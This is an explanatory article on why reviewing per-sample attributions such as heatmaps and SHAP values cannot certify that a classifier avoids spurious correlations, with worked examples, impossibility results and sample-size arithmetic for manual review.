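# Why checking individual explanations cannot certify that a classifier avoids spurious correlations

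## What is a per-sample explanation, and what would certifying a classifier require?

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "horse" or "car", or a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "healthy". It can give the right answer for the wrong reason, by responding to something that happens to accompany a class in the data but has no real connection to it. Developers and auditors look for this fault with per-sample explanations, which describe what drove the model's output on one input. Whether many sensible-looking explanations show that the model is sound depends on what such explanations measure and how much the auditor wants to conclude from them.

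### How a classifier acquires a shortcut

Most classifiers come from supervised learning. A developer collects labelled examples, chooses a family of functions with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, and runs an optimisation procedure that changes the parameters until the function f reproduces the labels with few errors. The developer then measures accuracy on a test set, usually a random portion of the examples held out from training.

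This procedure doesn't specify how f should reach its answers. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The model receives pictures and labels, but no information about what defines either kind of bird. If most of the waterbirds stand in front of water, a function that detects water will do nearly as well as one that detects birds.

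The water in these pictures is a confounder: an input feature that goes with a class in the training data but has no real connection to it. The statistical link between the confounder and the class is a spurious correlation, and it need not hold on new data. A shortcut is a decision strategy that relies on a confounder. (In causal inference "confounder" has a stricter meaning, a common cause of two things. Much of the machine-learning literature applies the word to the misleading feature itself, a habit that Steinmann and colleagues advise against but which is by now well established.)

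Under their formal definition, some input features are relevant to solving a task in the intended way, and any correlation between the label and a feature outside that set is spurious, even a perfect one. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the data alone which features are confounders. If the task were to classify habitats instead of birds, the water would be relevant and the bird would be the confounder. A model can exploit a spurious correlation that exists in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water, or one that is an accident of data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures.

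A classifier may rely on spurious features even when relevant ones are present. One common explanation is simplicity bias, which Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe as the tendency of neural networks, given several predictive cues, to use the ones that are easy to fit, such as background textures, colour casts and watermarks. If the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones, the spurious ones may also be better predictors on the available data. And a very large model can memorise the few training examples that lack the confounder, so it can fit them without learning to use other features.

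### Why test accuracy does not reveal it

A random split gives the test set the same confounders as the training set. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the effect with a network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller, so at least three rules solve the task: classifying by shape, by number of white pixels, or by location. All three also work on test pictures with the same arrangement, so the test score doesn't show which rule a network learned. A standard fully connected network learned the location rule, and its performance fell to random guessing when the stars and moons appeared in other places.

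The same thing happens with real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could make a reasonably good guess about the patient from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

An experiment by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, shows how large the gap can be. Their classifier sorted messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either, occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. To estimate how the classifier would do elsewhere, they collected 819 web pages on each subject. They also trained a second version after people had removed many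 of the misleading features from the data by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on the original test set | Accuracy on the new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

With two classes of equal size, 57.3% is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. But anyone who chose between the two versions by test accuracy would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

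A developer can respond by testing on data that differ systematically from the training data, which works if the difference affects the confounder. Varying the size of the stars and moons makes the rule that counts white pixels fail, but the location rule still works, so the tester needs some idea of what the shortcut might be. Explanations are attractive because they seem to let a reviewer recognise the problem by looking at what the model used, without having a shortcut in mind beforehand.

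A model that relies on a shortcut is usually called a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* reports that the horse got 89% of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and 6% of 35 when it could not, because it was reacting to a slight, involuntary jerk of the questioner's head at the correct number of taps.

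### Attributions and heatmaps

Many per-sample explanations consist of attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, contributed to the output. Colouring each pixel of an image by its score produces a heatmap.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, is a good method to understand in detail because its scores have a definite arithmetical meaning. A neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron takes in weighted values from the layer below and passes a value upwards, until the last layer yields a number f(x) for the input x; a positive number means that the network has detected the class. Relevance propagation then runs through the network in the opposite direction. It begins by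 giving the output neuron a relevance equal to f(x). Each neuron hands its relevance down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. If neuron i contributed zᵢⱼ to neuron j, and zⱼ is the total of all contributions to j, then

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

where the sum runs over all the neurons j that i feeds. The procedure repeats this step layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

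For example, suppose that f(x) = 8 and that two hidden neurons, A and B, contributed 6 and 2 to it, so their relevances are 6 and 2. If one third of A's input came from pixel 1 and two thirds from pixel 2, A passes 2 to pixel 1 and 4 to pixel 2. If B received 2 from pixel 2 and −1 from pixel 3, its total input is 1. Its relevance is twice that, so it passes 4 to pixel 2 and −2 to pixel 3. The final scores for pixels 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 8 and −2, which add up to f(x). Pixel 2 provided most of the evidence for the class, and pixel 3 provided evidence against it.

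That last property holds in general, because no layer creates or destroys relevance:

Σₚ Rₚ = f(x)

with p running over all the pixels. The scores are thus shares of one particular output. They also add up over regions, as Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, point out, so an auditor can total the relevance inside any part of the picture. With heatmaps of this kind they caught a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the image.

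Bach and colleagues note that many different sets of scores satisfy the sum rule and that some of these are meaningless. Their counterexample is a rule that gives every input a score with the same sign as the prediction, so that no part of an image could count as evidence against that prediction. As well as satisfying the sum rule, a method needs a sensible rule for sharing out relevance at each neuron. Practitioners choose among several variants of this rule, for instance to avoid dividing by a total close to zero. A heatmap therefore depends on the chosen rule as well as on the model and the input.

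Other methods measure somewhat different things. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Lapuschkin and colleagues stress that this describes how the function varies locally, not what produced the output. LIME, the perturbation method of Ribeiro and colleagues, blanks out random parts of the input, records the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

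These methods all explain the model's behaviour at or near one input, so they are local explanations. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general. One global technique, for example, synthesises an image that maximises the score for a class. Aggregate analysis falls between the two, examining the local explanations for a whole dataset together.

### Trusting a prediction and trusting a model

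Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trust that a person might want from an explanation. The first is trusting a prediction enough to act on it. In their example, a model diagnoses flu, and an explanation lists the patient's sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with medical knowledge and decide what to do for this patient. The second is trusting the model to behave reasonably on new patients after deployment.

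An explanation can account well for one prediction and still reveal little about the model as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues ask that an explanation be locally faithful, meaning that it matches how the model behaves near the input, but they note that "local fidelity does not imply global fidelity". A feature that matters to the model overall may not matter near a given input, and vice versa. A linear model gives each feature the same weight for every input, but in a nonlinear model, such as a modern classifier, the important features can change from one input to the next. Lapuschkin and colleagues show a network that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse, others by the sails and others by the bow. A faithful heatmap for a ship recognised by its sails would not show that the network relies on the wheelhouse for other ships.

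Ribeiro and colleagues accordingly say that explaining a single prediction is not enough to assess a whole model, and they propose showing the user several, chosen to be representative. This is surely better than one. But it changes the amount of evidence and not its kind, and it helps to spell out what a reviewer could be claiming at the end. Call the inputs whose explanations are available for inspection the review set. Then there are three claims of increasing strength:

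1. The model used no confounder in this prediction.
2. The model used no confounder in any prediction on the review set.
3. The model will use no confounder on any input that it meets in use.

A per-sample explanation bears directly on the claim about one prediction, but the reviewer must still assume that the attributions reflect what the model computed and that a person who sees relevance on a confounder will recognise the confounder. Checking the claim about the review set only requires repeating this judgement for each input. The claim about use concerns inputs that nobody has inspected, so no number of correct judgements about the review set entails it without a further premise about how the reviewed inputs relate to those the model will meet later.

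To certify a classifier here is to justify this third claim at a stated confidence. This requires a specified population of inputs, a decision about which features count as confounders, and an argument that gives, say, 95% confidence that the model relies on none of them in that population. It does not require proof that the model never relies on a confounder. Nobody can prove that from a sample, so it would be unfair to fault heatmaps for failing to do so.

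The third claim is at issue because people need it when they decide whether to deploy a model, and it can be false while the other two are true. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) describes how this happens in practice. A user gets a model from a third party without full access to the training data. The user's own, much smaller dataset happens to contain no example of the confounder. The model's predictions on this dataset are accurate and the explanations agree with what an expert would expect, so the user reasonably approves the model. It then fails on the first inputs where the confounder appears with the wrong class.

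## Why can a shortcut be missing from most of a classifier's heatmaps?

The best-known shortcut in this literature is the copyright tag that Lapuschkin and colleagues found a classifier using to recognise horses. The pictures come from PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset long used to compare image classifiers. Its photographs were downloaded automatically from Flickr, and the horse pictures in particular often carried a copyright tag, as Samek and Müller (2019) explain in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. About 20% of the horse pictures have one, at the bottom or bottom left. The other 80% have no tag, so their heatmaps cannot show relevance on it.

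### A tag on one horse picture in five

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on this dataset. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patterns from several areas of the picture as a long list of numbers and applies a linear rule to the list. The other was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and then on PASCAL VOC. The table gives their average precision, which measures how consistently a classifier ranks pictures that contain the object above pictures that don't, with 100 as a perfect score.

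| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Cow | 47.60 | 61.10 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 |
| Dog | 42.28 | 76.17 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99 | 72.12 |

The classifier does almost as well on horses, where the difference is not statistically significant, but much worse on cows, sheep and dogs. In hindsight this looks odd, but the scores don't rule out that horses were easier to recognise in these pictures.

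In the heatmaps for a tagged horse picture, the neural network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay mostly on the tag in the lower left corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested whether the tag affected the classifications. When they cut it out of a horse picture that the Fisher vector classifier had recognised, the classifier no longer detected a horse. The relevance in the corner disappeared and the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. The same edit left the neural network's output virtually unchanged. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, in which the Fisher vector classifier had correctly found no horse, and the classifier then detected one.

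This kind of trial is called an insertion test. It adds a suspected confounder to an input or removes it, then measures the change in the prediction. It gives better evidence than the heatmap that prompted it because it changes only the tag in the picture.

Modern architectures can also learn this shortcut. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports that in a similar experiment VGG16, a deep network, trained on the same dataset, also relied on artefacts in the pictures. The neural network in the earlier comparison probably avoided the shortcut because of what it had learned from ImageNet, which has classes for zebras and sorrel horses.

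On the untagged pictures, the Fisher vector classifier often relied on hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition. A strict reviewer would have objected to the hurdles too, but no heatmap of an untagged picture could have revealed the tag. Other confounders are much rarer. In the datasets that Linhardt and colleagues used, a grey frame surrounds 2.8% of the training pictures of mountain bikes, and coloured patches appear in 1.5% of the training pictures of melanocytic nevi, a common kind of mole. At those rates, at least 97 in 100 heatmaps for the affected class would be free of the confounder, however much the model relied on it in the rest.

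### What an inactive detector contributes

Even such a strong dependence often doesn't show in a heatmap when the tag is absent, because of how attributions are calculated.

Suppose that one neuron in a network, neuron i, detects the tag. Its activation aᵢ is positive when the tag is in the picture and zero otherwise. Linhardt and colleagues show, as a step towards a method for pruning networks, that several common attribution methods assign relevance to such a neuron according to the same pattern. The share that it receives through neuron j in the next layer is

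Rᵢⱼ = aᵢ ρ(wᵢⱼ) dⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from i to j, and ρ is an increasing function with ρ(0) = 0. The simplest choice is ρ(w) = w. The factor dⱼ reflects what the rest of the network does with neuron j. The relevance of neuron i is the sum of the shares over all j.

The derivation is shortest for a method called gradient × input, which multiplies each value by the rate at which the output y changes with it. Neuron i can affect the output only through the neurons that it feeds. If zⱼ is the total input to neuron j, then raising aᵢ by one unit raises zⱼ by wᵢⱼ, so the chain rule gives

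aᵢ ∂y/∂aᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢ wᵢⱼ ∂y/∂zⱼ

and dⱼ is ∂y/∂zⱼ. For layer-wise relevance propagation, dⱼ is the relevance of neuron j divided by the sum of all the contributions to it. For Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients over a series of inputs, dⱼ is an average of ∂y/∂zⱼ along the way from zero to the actual activations.

All these versions contain the factor aᵢ, which is zero when the tag is absent. The product is then also zero, however large the weight is. A neuron with no relevance passes none to the pixels, so the tag detector does not appear in the heatmap. This omission is correct, because the detector added nothing to the score for that picture.

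### Two models with identical heatmaps

In a toy example, h is 1 if a picture contains a horse and 0 if not, and t is 1 if it contains the tag and 0 if not. Model A computes the score 2h, and model B computes 2h + 3t. Each model labels a picture "horse" if its score is above 1.

| Picture | Score of A | Score of B | B's relevance on the horse | B's relevance on the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse without tag | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
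| Horse with tag | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Car without tag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car with tag | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If only horse pictures have the tag, as in the training data, both models classify every picture correctly. Their labels differ only on the tagged car, which B labels a horse. On every untagged picture, the two models produce the same score and the same attributions, so a reviewer who sees only untagged pictures can't tell them apart, no matter how many pictures they check or how carefully they look.

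The example is simpler than a real network, in which many neurons may respond weakly to the same thing. A shortcut may leave traces in a trained network even on inputs without the confounder, but B shows that it doesn't have to.

### Gradients and altered copies

The plain gradient might avoid this problem, because it measures how sensitive the score is to a feature instead of how much the feature contributed. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a paper on explaining language models, points out that a model can be sensitive to an input that did not matter for the prediction at hand. For example, the derivative of model B's score with respect to t is 3 on every picture, tagged or not, while for model A it is 0. A reviewer who could see that derivative would immediately know which model was which.

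Unfortunately t is not an input to an image classifier. The inputs are pixels, and the network has to compute t from them. Suppose that s measures how closely the corner of the picture resembles the tag, and that the detector is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the most familiar building block of modern networks. Such a unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold:

t = max(0, s − 5)

A tagged corner might have s = 6, which gives t = 1. A corner full of grass might have s = 1, which gives t = 0. If someone brightens one pixel of the grass a little, s may rise to 1.1, but t and its effect on the score stay at 0. For the grass image, the gradient of B's score with respect to each pixel therefore equals A's. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, calls this saturation and notes that any purely local method is vulnerable to it because the function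 itself is flat there.

A gradient can even miss a feature that is fully present. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the feature accounts for the whole output, but the gradient is zero.

A developer with full access to the network could compute the gradient with respect to the hidden neuron instead of the pixels, and for B this would still be 3. But a network has thousands of unlabelled hidden neurons, and most of them have some influence on the output. To recognise this one as a problem, the developer would have to find out that it detects tags.

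Methods that test altered copies of the picture have a related problem. LIME blanks out parts of the image, which can remove a tag but will hardly ever create one. Blanking out a corner full of grass leaves t at zero, so A and B give the same output for every copy, and LIME produces the same explanation for both.

The result is different if the alterations bring in the tag. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, compares the input with a set of baseline inputs, usually a sample of the data. For a model that simply adds up its features, as B does, the attribution of t is the weight multiplied by the difference between t and its average over the baseline. If a fifth of the baseline pictures have the tag, that average is 0.2, and a picture without the tag gets

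3 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.6

For model A the attribution would be 0. In a model that relies on the tag, the missing tag counts as evidence against "horse", and a heatmap could show this as negative relevance on an ordinary patch of grass, which a reviewer might or might not find suspicious. This is an exception to the claim that inputs without the confounder reveal nothing about the shortcut. It holds only because the baseline includes tagged pictures, and without them the attribution would be 0.

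### What one bad heatmap can settle

A single exception refutes the claim that a model relies on no confounder. One picture whose relevance sits on a copyright tag, confirmed by an insertion test, is therefore enough to reject a classifier. Sound-looking heatmaps don't prove the claim, however many there are. A and B are both certain to produce a sound heatmap on a tag-free horse picture, and by Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than under the other. A reviewer who began by thinking A and B equally likely should therefore still think so after a thousand such heatmaps.

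The asymmetry is also the best argument for reviewing individual explanations. Samek and Müller write that in the extreme case an explanation can reveal a classifier's misbehaviour from a single test image, whereas traditional evaluation needs a large test set. The horse classifier supports this. Its test score was excellent, and a larger test set from the same source would only have repeated the result. The tag also went unnoticed for almost a decade in a benchmark that many researchers used. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that anyone checking the data would naturally have looked at the horses. The heatmap highlighted the corner of the picture before anyone suspected it, and testing that suspicion took only a little image editing.

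This is a strong reason to produce heatmaps and look at them, but it assumes that the review set contains a tagged picture. Heatmaps that look sound are evidence against a shortcut only to the extent that the confounder, if there was one, had a fair chance of appearing in the reviewed inputs.

The insertion test is needed because a high attribution can also mislead. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) examines the values that SHAP is designed to approximate, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players. The paper constructs functions and inputs for which a feature irrelevant to the prediction has a non-zero value, an irrelevant feature scores higher than a relevant one, or a relevant feature has a value of exactly zero. These results hold for exact Shapley values, so a better approximation would not fix the problem.

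### A theorem about complete and linear attributions

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result, which applies to features that are present in the picture as well as to absent confounders. It covers every attribution method that satisfies two axioms, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do.

The axiom of completeness requires the attributions to account for the whole difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. If φⱼ is the attribution of feature j, x the input, and X an input drawn from the baseline, then

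Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

where E denotes the average. The baseline may be a sample of the data or a single reference input, such as a black image.

Linearity requires that when a model is the sum of several parts, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions for those parts. So in a model that adds together one function for each feature, a feature's attribution comes only from its own function.

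Together, these two requirements restrict what an attribution can express, though both sound reasonable and many people regard them as a merit of these methods. For a function g of one feature, completeness means that the feature's attribution is g at the actual value minus the average of g over the baseline. The attribution doesn't depend on the slope of g at the actual value or on its shape between the baseline values and the actual value.

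For example, let the feature be the brightness b of a patch in the corner of the picture, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The actual patch is white and the baseline is black. Here are three possible functions:

- g₁(b) = 1.5, which ignores brightness;
- g₂(b) = 3|b − ½|, which falls until the patch is mid-grey and then rises;
- g₃(b) = 3 − 3|b − ½|, which rises until mid-grey and then falls.

The functions g₁, g₂ and g₃ all have the value 1.5 at both ends, so the attribution is zero for each. But darkening the white patch slightly leaves the output unchanged under g₁, lowers it under g₂ and raises it under g₃. A feature can therefore receive zero attribution even when a small change to it in the explained input would change the model's output.

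A large attribution is no better than a zero for predicting how the model responds to a small change. Suppose a developer adds the same steep ramp to all three functions. The ramp climbs from 0 to 4 as b goes from 0.4 to 0.6 and is flat everywhere else. All three attributions become 4, but the slopes near the white patch don't change.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result in terms of hypothesis tests. An auditor wants to decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near an input, such as "insensitive to this feature" and "sensitive to it", and may use any rule based on the attributions. If the rule outputs "sensitive" with probability q for a certain set of attributions, it does so for every model with those attributions. It is therefore correct with probability q for a sensitive model and 1 − q for an insensitive one. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they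 would if the auditor ignored the attributions and tossed a coin, weighted or not. Bilodeau and colleagues also apply this result to spurious features such as watermarks.

The argument holds only if the model class contains functions that have the same attributions but behave differently near the input. Functions made of a few straight pieces, such as g₂ and g₃, are enough, and neural networks can easily represent them. The baseline must also extend beyond the neighbourhood in question. If the auditor asked about all brightness values from 0 to 1, the bends in g₂ and g₃ would fall inside the neighbourhood, and it would no longer be possible to choose the function's behaviour there and then adjust it elsewhere to get the desired attribution.

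The theorem guarantees that misleading models exist but does not establish how often training produces one. Someone who uses SHAP to look for ideas about what a model might be doing can reasonably discount this worst case. But an auditor who wants to certify a model needs a reason to think that this particular model is not one of the misleading ones, and the attributions cannot provide that reason.

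### What remains possible

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which does not satisfy completeness. By definition, the gradient correctly describes how the output responds to sufficiently small changes in the input, and it would distinguish g₁, g₂ and g₃. It can't show the effect of larger changes, such as when an entire tag appears and pushes a detector over its threshold.

Linear models are also safe. Their score is a weighted sum of the features, and each feature's attribution is its weight times its distance from the baseline average. An auditor who knows that distance can divide the attribution by it to recover the weight, unless the distance is zero. However, few people need SHAP to read the weights of a linear model.

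Integrated Gradients assigns zero to a feature that the model ignores everywhere, and so does SHAP if it replaces features independently of each other. With these methods, non-zero relevance on the tag therefore means that the model depends on the tag somewhere between the baseline and the input, although zero relevance doesn't show that the model ignores it.

A finding about one model may also not hold for a retrained version. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers features that are strongly correlated, as a horse and a tag would be if nearly every horse picture had a tag. Training could then produce a model that relies more on the horse or an equally accurate one that relies more on the tag. A faithful ranking of features has to differ between these two models, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both, so no method that ranks every pair of features can be both faithful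 and stable. A developer who retrains a classifier should therefore not assume that earlier explanations still apply.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model more directly. The auditor first chooses a specific question, such as whether the output can change by more than a given amount when certain pixels vary within a given range. The auditor then runs the model on many inputs altered within that range and checks the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, with enough evaluations, this method answers the question at a chosen level of confidence and can outperform much more complicated attribution methods.

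But the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and even a small copyright tag covers many pixels. Random changes to that many pixels would almost never produce a legible tag. An auditor who already has the tag can treat it as a single feature that is either present or absent, so two evaluations per picture are enough. Researchers exposed the horse classifier this way by pasting the tag into pictures, but they had already learned what to paste from a heatmap of a tagged horse.

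## How many explanations must be checked, and how much work is that?

A review can expose a shortcut only if at least one reviewed input contains the confounder. If the reviewer picks inputs at random, the chance of this depends on how many inputs they review and on the confounder's prevalence, which is the share of a class's inputs that contain it.

### The chance of drawing a confounded input

Let p be the prevalence. A randomly drawn input of the affected class lacks the confounder with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all lack it with probability

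(1 − p)ⁿ

With the copyright tag on 20% of the horse pictures, ten random horse pictures are all free of it with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. To have at least a 95% chance of drawing one tagged picture, the reviewer needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which means

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so n is roughly 3/p. A confounder half as common takes twice as many heatmaps to find.

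The table applies the exact formula to the horse tag and to three confounders in the datasets of Linhardt and colleagues. In the last column, the reviewer is assumed to notice the problem in only half of the confounded heatmaps, so each draw exposes the shortcut with probability p/2 instead of p.

| Confounder | Prevalence in its class | Heatmaps needed | Needed if the reviewer notices half |
|---|---|---|---|
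| Watermark on cartons | 43.8% | 6 | 13 |
| Copyright tag on horses | 20% | 14 | 29 |
| Grey frame around mountain bikes | 2.8% | 106 | 213 |
| Coloured patch beside moles | 1.5% | 199 | 398 |

Anyone who looks at 20 or 30 heatmaps per class will probably see the watermark and the tag, but finding the frame and the patch requires looking at far more. A reviewer who checks ten random heatmaps of moles has only a 14% chance of seeing a coloured patch.

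### From one class to a whole classifier

The figures in the table apply when the reviewer already knows which class to check. Otherwise, the reviewer must sample every class separately. For a classifier with 1,000 classes and a prevalence of 1.5%, that means checking 199,000 heatmaps. At ten seconds each, the review takes about 553 hours, or 14 working weeks of 40 hours.

Sampling from the whole dataset instead of class by class doesn't reduce the number of heatmaps needed. If one class in 1,000 has the confounder and all classes are the same size, only 0.0015% of all inputs contain it, and the formula still gives about 200,000 heatmaps. The 95% chance of drawing a confounder also applies to each class separately. If every class had its own confounder, equally common within that class, about 50 of the 1,000 confounders would not appear in the sample. A 95% chance of drawing all 1,000 requires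 654 heatmaps per class, which would take about 1,800 hours to review.

Ten seconds may be too low an estimate. In one experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, people reviewed ten explanations of text classifications, each listing ten words, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Each round of ten took 3.6 minutes on average, or about 22 seconds per explanation. At that pace, checking the 199,000 heatmaps would take almost 1,200 hours.

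Small tasks take much less work. The skin dataset with the coloured patches has eight diagnoses, so checking 199 heatmaps for each means checking 1,592 in total, which takes four and a half hours. That seems a modest amount of work for checking a medical product.

Researchers and companies report that manual review becomes impractical on large datasets. Lapuschkin and colleagues call expert analysis of individual heatmaps "a laborious and costly process which does not scale well". They had inspected heatmaps for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes by hand and still missed a second shortcut, involving the padding at the edges of aeroplane pictures.

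For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. One company was developing models to detect facial expressions in videos of drivers. Its engineers expected a smile detector to respond to the mouth, and on tiny datasets they could use heatmaps to work out why it sometimes detected smiles that weren't there. They could also judge the sequence of heatmaps for a single video, but not the heatmaps for 100 million frames. At ten seconds per frame, checking that many would take about 278,000 hours.

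The company found no easy way to summarise the frames either. Another organisation in the interviews planned to average attributions over many loan applicants, which makes sense because a column such as "age" means the same thing for every applicant. An average heatmap means very little, because the same pixel may show a mouth in one frame and a car window in the next. The company considered grouping similar heatmaps automatically, but people would still have had to label the groups.

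### What a clean review does establish

The formula also gives the best argument for manual review. Suppose a reviewer checks n randomly drawn heatmaps and finds nothing wrong. Let r be the rate of visible reliance, meaning the share of inputs in the sampled population whose heatmaps this reviewer would object to. If r were greater than 3/n, the chance of a clean sample would be less than about 5%. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that r is at most about 3/n.

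This is the rule of three, which is popular in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who might conclude that an operation is safe because they have had no complications in a series of cases. The paper credits the formula to Hanley and advises using it for more than 30 cases. A surgeon with 100 uneventful operations can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 1% or 2%. Similarly, someone who checks 300 heatmaps and finds no problem in any of them can rule out only a problem rate above about 1%.

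The rule has considerable advantages for an auditor. It needs no guess about what the confounder looks like, and it covers all visible confounders together. It also doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so a company with 100 million frames needs no more heatmaps for a 1% limit than one with 10,000. (One per cent of 100 million frames is still a million frames, however.)

The thousand uninformative heatmaps in the earlier example don't contradict the rule, because they all came from pictures without tags. If the reviewer had drawn a thousand pictures from a population in which one in five horses has a tag, the heatmaps would almost certainly have shown whether the model relied on it. An auditor who expects the model to be used on the same population, and who can tolerate a shortcut that affects 1% of inputs, might reasonably stop after 300 clean heatmaps.

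### What the bound leaves out

The rule of three limits r, the fraction of heatmaps in which the reviewer would notice a problem, not the prevalence p. If the reviewer notices a fraction d of the confounded heatmaps, then r = pd, and the limit on p is 3/(nd). With d = 0.5, noticing no problem in 300 heatmaps limits p to 2%, instead of the 1% for d = 1. Medical reviewers face the same difficulty. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper, gives the rule of three and recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting adverse effects were.

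d may fall as confounders become rarer. Psychologists have found that people searching a long series of images for something, such as a weapon in baggage X-rays, miss it more often when it is rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite experiments in which the share of missed targets rose from 10% to 30% or 40% when targets were made rarer and nothing else changed. Their own meta-analysis combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from other things about equally well, but demanded more evidence before reporting one. Professionals such as radiologists were not reliably better in this respect than novices.

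This result may not fully apply to heatmaps. The effect was larger when participants were told after each image whether they had been right, and people reviewing heatmaps normally aren't told. Two of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues discuss, on road hazards and on blood cells, found no such shift without this feedback. But Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, gave no feedback and still found the effect. Their 60 participants looked for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. Those who saw a T in 10% of the displays missed it more often than those who saw one in 50%. Most of the difference seemed to come from lapses of attention, and a reviewer checking thousands of sound heatmaps has at least as much opportunity for those.

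These participants also knew what they were looking for. The calculation with p/2 assumes that the reviewer misses cases at random, so a confounder missed once may be caught the next time. A reviewer who doesn't recognise a confounder as a problem will miss it every time, so d is zero for that confounder and a larger sample doesn't help.

The rule also requires random and independent draws, and few review sets satisfy this. Frames from one video are nearly copies of each other, and scans from one hospital have the same equipment in the background. For checking whether some hospitals leave a metal token in the picture, 300 scans from three hospitals are effectively a sample of three.

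Deliberately choosing which images to review can matter even more. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) added a hospital tag to half of the X-rays of healthy knees and 2.5% of those of arthritic knees, then trained a classifier to detect arthritis. They compared three ways of selecting images for review. The last column of the table applies the formula for random draws within each selection.

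| Images selected | Share with the tag | Heatmaps needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Those with the most confident predictions | 56% | 4 |
| Random | 25% | 11 |
| Those with the least confident predictions | 2% | 149 |

The tag was easy to learn, so the model was most confident when it could use the tag. A developer who concentrated on uncertain predictions, a natural way to look for faults, would have had to check many times more heatmaps. Selecting confident predictions works well here, but it relies on the shortcut being easier than the real task. It also means that the rule of three no longer applies to the dataset as a whole.

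Even a perfect reviewer with a random sample learns only about the population that the sample came from. In a second experiment, Koebler and colleagues used 1,800 pictures each of benign and malignant skin lesions. Half of the benign pictures contained a coloured bandage, but only ten of the malignant ones did. A reviewer who checked 100 malignant pictures would more likely than not have seen no bandages and concluded, correctly, that fewer than 3% of such pictures contain one. In the test set, bandages were equally common in both classes, and the model did badly on malignant lesions that had one. A reviewer would have found the bandages almost at once in the benign pictures, which is a good reason to review every class. But a confounder can also be rare in every class and become common later, for example if it appears in scans from a hospital that supplied 1% of the data and then buys the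 finished model.

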